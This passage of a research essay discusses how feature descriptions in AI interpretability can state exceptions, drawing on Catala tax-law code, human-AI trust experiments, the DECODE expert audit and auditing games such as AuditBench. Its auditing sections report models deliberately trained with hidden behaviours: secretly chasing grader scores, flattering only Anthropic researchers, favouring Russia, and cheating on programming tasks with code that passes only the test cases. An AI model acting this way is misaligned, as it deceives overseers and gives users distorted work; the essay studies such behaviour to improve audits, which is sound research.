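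The other 14.6%, about 1.1 million reports, went to a person. The software holds a report back if it doesn't recognise the pattern of results, or if the pathologist who wrote the rules wanted someone to check such cases. A tool for feature descriptions could likewise mark unfamiliar cases, such as a capital-city name in a kind of text that nobody has tested, instead of predicting that the feature is inactive whenever no rule covers the input.

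### Tax law written as defaults and exceptions

Catala is a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as tax and benefit rules. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based it on a version of default logic with priorities between defaults, because statutes usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later. For example, the opening paragraph of Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home leave the profit out of their taxable income, but someone who read only that paragraph would miss three later ones. One limits the benefit to $250,000, another raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third cancels the whole benefit for anyone who has used it for another sale in the previous two years.

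A Catala program places each piece of code next to the paragraph of law it translates, so that a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. If two definitions of the same amount apply to one case and neither has priority, Catala reports an error and points to both. At least for feature descriptions, this is better than resolving the conflict by rule order, because the error shows the describer which inputs to test next.

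Merigoux and colleagues translated the French family benefits, defined in 27 articles of law and various executive orders, into a program of about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared its results with the official online simulator's and found no differences. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they also read its source code and found a missing exception. The code applied the income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, who are exempt from it. The developers corrected the code after Merigoux and colleagues reported the error.

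In this case, a missing exception caused an error that a comparison of outputs failed to reveal. Presumably none of the test households was an overseas family with one child and a high income, just as a random sample of text may not contain the word "short". The discovery is weaker evidence of Catala's value, since people who read all 27 articles closely might have found the error whatever language they were writing in.

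The work is also slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to translate about 15% of Section 121. They expected the rest to be easier, because most of the interacting exceptions are in the part they had finished.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could read Catala code. Eighteen law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before, received a short introduction to Catala and then spent 10 minutes reading a Catala translation of the start of Section 121. They answered a questionnaire, spent 15 minutes asking questions, and answered it again. The researchers had planted a bug in the code by changing a comparison from "at most" to "at least".

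In the second round, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says and nothing more. Only two of them had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but the other five were willing to certify code that was wrong. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the students would have done better or worse with ordinary code or a plain English summary. The bug was also a wrong symbol, and a missing exception might be harder to notice.

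*CUTECat* (2024), which presents an automated testing tool for Catala programs, makes the related point that translating a law into code means interpreting it, and that lawyers and programmers can still misinterpret it when they work together. A feature description is easier to check because the describer can run the model.

An auditor could instead ask a language model to apply a list of exceptions, but this isn't always reliable. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested eight models on 225 scenarios from immigration rules, an invented law on spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. The strongest models were right on all 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, which an applicant can meet in any of several ways. But models failed on some sets of rules that combined several clauses under two or more levels of "unless". The cases they failed also changed when developers updated the models.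 An auditor would do better to have the language model judge whether each condition holds, such as whether "Washington" stands for a government, and have an ordinary program apply the priorities.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

"Trust the AI, except on small circles" is a default with an exception. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn such rules from experience. Participants watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The participants couldn't work out for themselves which objects were defective, so they could earn money only by learning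 when Marvin made mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam, so the results describe the more successful players. People scored higher when Marvin's mistakes fitted one condition, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also tended to fall when the objects had more visible properties. These results support using descriptions with few exceptions. But a second condition may also have made Marvin wrong more often, which would lower even a perfect player's score.

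One player's record shows how people can learn an exception too narrowly. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The player first learned to reject its answer for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another mistake with a small red circle, the player worked out that colour didn't matter. A written description of the exception could have saved this player a lot of money, but the experiment didn't include one.

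Bansal and colleagues then made Marvin's mistakes less regular. When Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that met the condition, and never on others, people still improved over time. But when it was wrong on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, the share of people who chose the best action stayed close to 50%. If the same applies to features, unexplained gaps make it harder for people to learn the exceptions that can be explained.

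The payments may explain part of this result. When Marvin was right about 85% of ordinary objects, accepting its answer earned one cent on average ($0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$), compared with four cents when it was always right. A player who always pressed the button lost very little, so players had less reason to learn the rule.

### Being told where an AI goes wrong

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people written descriptions of an AI's exceptions. They recruited 225 participants to identify fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or name birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with a warning wherever the AI was known to be weak. For example, participants might be warned that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of review.

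Each participant judged 30 items. The AI answered 95% of the 20 ordinary items correctly, but only 40% and 20% of the items in two weak groups of five each. Its answers were fixed in advance to control these rates. For birds, for example, one weak group was two species of wren and the other was two species of woodpecker.

People who had the AI with warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings on any of the tasks, so the study gives only weak evidence that the warnings themselves improved overall accuracy.

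The best evidence for warnings comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, because they trusted wrong answers. People who also saw the warning did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. Warning people about an exception can therefore prevent harm that a recommendation alone causes, if they can find the right answer themselves once they doubt the AI.

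The warnings made no significant difference on the weak groups of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do with them. In principle, people could have reversed the answers, since there were only two possible labels and reversing an answer with a 20% chance of being right gives one with an 80% chance. An exception in a feature description should be easier to use because it states the reversed prediction, as in "silent where the name stands for a government".

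Cabrera and colleagues also say that warnings made people rely more on the AI where there was no warning. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone were about 13 to 14 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and people with warnings were about 20 to 21 points more accurate. On ordinary satellite images, the gap between the two AI groups was about one point. But they found no significant difference between these groups on ordinary items in any task, so the effect may not be real. If it is, it helped here only because the AI was correct on 95% of the items without warnings. The extra reliance would do harm if the list of the AI's weak groups were incomplete. Participants' stated trust in the AI didn't differ significantly either, so asking auditors how much they trust a description may not reveal that they rely on it more.

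Written descriptions can cover only the failures that someone has found. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an alternative by Mozannar and colleagues, which teaches people with examples from regions where a model fails, could cover failures that nobody has described. For features, this would mean showing the label alongside a few inputs on which the feature is silent, including some where the silence has no known explanation.

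### Experts looking for faults in descriptions

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the human audit closest to the missing study. Three interpretability researchers checked features from a 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B, using a program, also called DECODE, that shows 20 texts on which a feature fires, three descriptions by different language models, and scores for each description. They sorted the features into five categories: well explained, arbitrarily split from another feature, missing a pattern in spelling or word form, missing a pattern in context, and noisy. Each researcher labelled 138 to 168 features or pairs of features in about two hours, and a classifier trained on these judgments labelled the rest.

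The category that Kim and colleagues call "incoherent splitting" extends the idea of absorption to pairs of features that divide one concept for no apparent reason. One expert found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that fires on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each feature's description was accurate for the texts it came with, so the expert could see the problem only by reading the two side by side.

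DECODE treats such a pair as a failure and excludes it from further analysis. A default with an exception could keep both features usable: "Normally fires on words starting with 'sta', but not on 'state', where feature 13256 fires instead." Without this exception, someone who used the first feature to search for "sta" words would miss every use of "state". Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often omitted exceptions cause such errors.

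The three audits assigned only 57, 18 and 42 features to this category, at most 0.35% of the total. That is surprisingly few, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. One likely reason is that DECODE by default shows the expert a pair of features only if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.40. In the smaller Gemma model, the "short" feature pointed only slightly in the S direction, so DECODE would probably not show the expert a pair like that.

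To measure the quality of the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features to which at least one expert had given a final category by hand. A language model and one of the researchers labelled these features from the same evidence, and the researcher made the final decision. Scores are the average F1 over the five categories:

| Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds, no expert | 0.36 |
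| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, only features labelled by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that audits should combine several experts' judgments, but most of the benefit in the table seems to come from inspecting more features. A single expert did about as well as all three together on features that expert had personally inspected. The three together had inspected every feature in the reference set, so they didn't have to depend on the classifier. Majority voting changed only 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones.

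The experts recognised noisy features much better than the automatic thresholds did, recovering 67% to 87% of them. The thresholds recovered 10% and labelled more than half of them well explained. The thresholds did better on arbitrary splits, recovering 77%, while the experts recovered only 23% to 44% with the help of their classifiers. High recall is easier for a method that puts too many features in a category, but the experts' result is still worrying for anyone who relies on people to notice exceptions. All of these figures depend on one researcher's view of the correct labels.

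The descriptions helped the experts in some cases and misled them in others. When the example texts were hard to interpret, a phrase shared by several descriptions gave the experts something to look for. But one expert, who read the descriptions before the texts, searched for the idea of "missing" in the texts for one feature, found few matches and rejected that description, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed two other judgments in a similar way, while the two who read the texts first reversed none for this reason. Another expert asked for a way to type in a text and see whether the feature fires, which would be especially useful for finding exceptions.

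### Games and benchmarks with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to behave badly in some way and see whether teams who don't know the secret can discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that graded it, and three of the four teams discovered this. The result is encouraging for human audits, but four teams are too few to show how much the descriptions of features contributed, let alone whether better exceptions would have helped the fourth team. Teams also can't play again once they know the answer.

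*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model to repeat the test many times. The researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

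With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Descriptions of SAE features gave little benefit for any type of target, but they did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards laws on AI. For one version of the model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in one run out of 16 without the descriptions and in eight with them, after seeing features about regulation and criticism of governments. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

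An accurate description wasn't always enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool showed the auditor a directly relevant feature, about the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. The auditor needed a better hypothesis, which a more precise description of when the feature fires would probably not have supplied.

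Sheshadri and colleagues don't report whether missing exceptions caused any failures, and their SAE tool would make such failures hard to see. The tool lists the most active features on each token of 50 general prompts. A feature that is inactive because of an exception doesn't appear, and an auditor would notice its absence only if they knew it should have been listed.

Some of the hidden behaviours are exceptions. One model gives normal feedback to most people but only praise to researchers at Anthropic. The auditor rarely found this with chat alone, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The tool helped because some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested a condition to test. Finding exceptions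 in features may likewise require the auditor to generate many possible conditions and then run the model on each.

An audit can fail because the planted behaviour is weak or absent, even when the auditor and the tool are good. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model did. Still, anyone testing descriptions on a model with a planted exception should first check that the exception is there.

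### When a list of exceptions makes people careless

Readers may assume that a neat list of exceptions is complete. AuditBench provides the clearest warning about machine auditors. One of its tools gave the auditor summaries of conversations that another program had held with the target. In runs where the auditor read them, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, the auditor used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

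Whether a list of exceptions does more good than harm depends on how complete it is and how much checking it replaces. Suppose an auditor who has only a bare label runs the model on a random share $c$ of the inputs that match it, and so catches that share of the gaps. With a list, the auditor applies every listed exception correctly but checks only a share $c'$ of the rest. If the list covers a share $k$ of all the gaps, it leaves more errors than the bare label when

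$$(1 - c')(1 - k) > 1 - c.$$

Suppose an auditor who has the list checks a third as many inputs as they would have without it. The list must then cover more than half of the gaps to help an auditor who would have checked 60% of the inputs, but only 11% of them to help one who would have checked 15%. A short, incomplete list is therefore most dangerous for careful auditors. For the many features that nobody would have checked much anyway, a partial list should help.

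Mentioning exceptions has had different effects in different experiments. In Byrne's study of conditional reasoning, mentioning that the library might be closed made people less willing to draw a conclusion. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, mentioning an AI's weaknesses may have made people rely on it more elsewhere. The way the exceptions were presented may explain the difference. Byrne's participants didn't know whether the library was open, while Cabrera and colleagues showed a warning on exactly the items it applied to, so people could mistake the absence of a warning for a sign that nothing was wrong. A tool that shows an exception only when it applies would save reading time, but it might also encourage this mistake.

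An auditing tool can include some simple precautions. It can show the rate of unexplained gaps next to the listed exceptions, along with the number of inputs used to calculate that rate. It can also show example texts before the description, because the descriptions misled the early judgments of only one expert in the DECODE study, and that expert had read the descriptions first. Finally, it can prompt the auditor to check a random sample of inputs for which the rules seem to give a clear answer. One of the DECODE experts proposed a similar check for labels that the classifier had assigned with high confidence.

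Researchers could measure false confidence directly by choosing features with several known exceptions and omitting one exception from the list that some auditors receive. Other auditors would get the complete list or only a bare label, and all of them could run the model on any text they liked. If auditors with the incomplete list found the missing exception less often than those with the bare label, the list would have made them careless. A study of this size is feasible. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people, most of whom had never tried to find faults in a model, audited AI systems for 12 minutes in each of two conditions. A fourth group could use a program that applies the incomplete list for them, which would also provide the missing test of a tool for defaults.
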